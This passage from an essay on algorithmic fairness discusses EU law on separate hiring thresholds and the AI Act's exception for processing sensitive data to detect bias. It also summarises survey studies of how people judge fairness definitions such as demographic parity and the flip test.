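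### Europe and the data needed to find bias

Separate thresholds are also hard to defend under European law. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex. The Court had earlier accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates, provided that the employer considered each person's circumstances and could make exceptions. A lower threshold for women looks more like the Swedish rule.

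A company cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law generally restricts the use of such information. Article 4a of the amended AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now allows companies to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a company must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also keep the data secure, limit its reuse and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The exception covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring and credit, as well as other AI systems and models.

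The duty to delete the data suits audits and corrections made during training, but not a post-processing method that needs each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system is in use. Sex and age are not among the specially protected kinds of data, so a company does not need Article 4a to run a flip test on them, though it still has to follow ordinary data protection and discrimination law.

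The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but does not specify which measure of fairness to use.

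### What the public considers fair

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked online participants to compare two algorithms' predictions about the same people and choose the more discriminatory algorithm. In one scenario the algorithms predicted the risk of committing a crime, and in the other the risk of skin cancer. The researchers then checked which mathematical definition of fairness best matched each participant's choices. Demographic parity was the most common best match in both scenarios, even when the researchers explained the more complicated definitions to participants.

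This is weaker evidence against individual fairness than it may seem, because participants compared only group measures. They also saw predictions for different people rather than for two versions of one person's record. Someone who dislikes both unequal rates between groups and predictions that change when only the sensitive attribute changes would still have appeared to favour demographic parity.

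Saxena and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked online participants how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants who differed in how likely they were to repay. The officer could give everything to the applicant more likely to repay, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split would be about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants tended to prefer the proportional split.

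A second experiment added the applicants' race. Participants were more favourable to giving all the money to the better applicant when he was black than when he was white. The researchers interpreted this as some support for affirmative action. Because changing only an applicant's race changed the average judgement of what was fair, a rule based on these answers could fail the flip test.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because an officer can compromise by dividing money between applicants, which a yes-or-no prediction does not allow. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), an experiment on who should receive public services, found that judgements depended on both the situation and the person answering.

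*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) also found that people's views on which facts about a defendant an algorithm should use in bail decisions varied with their politics and their personal experience of the bail system. This question is closer to the flip test because it concerns the information behind a decision, not its results for groups. Self-interest can also affect judgements. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour.

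Surveys like these can help a company predict which decisions people will accept and which it will need to explain. They could also help define which applicants count as similar. But they can't make an unlawful threshold lawful, and a majority may be comfortable with a rule that treats a minority badly.

These studies also did not offer participants the choice the employer faces. A survey could ask people to choose between the single threshold, which leaves the interview rates unequal, and the separate thresholds, which make the rates equal but let some applicants' results depend on their sex. Asking the same people again after they learn their own score and sex would show how much their answers depend on whether they gain or lose.
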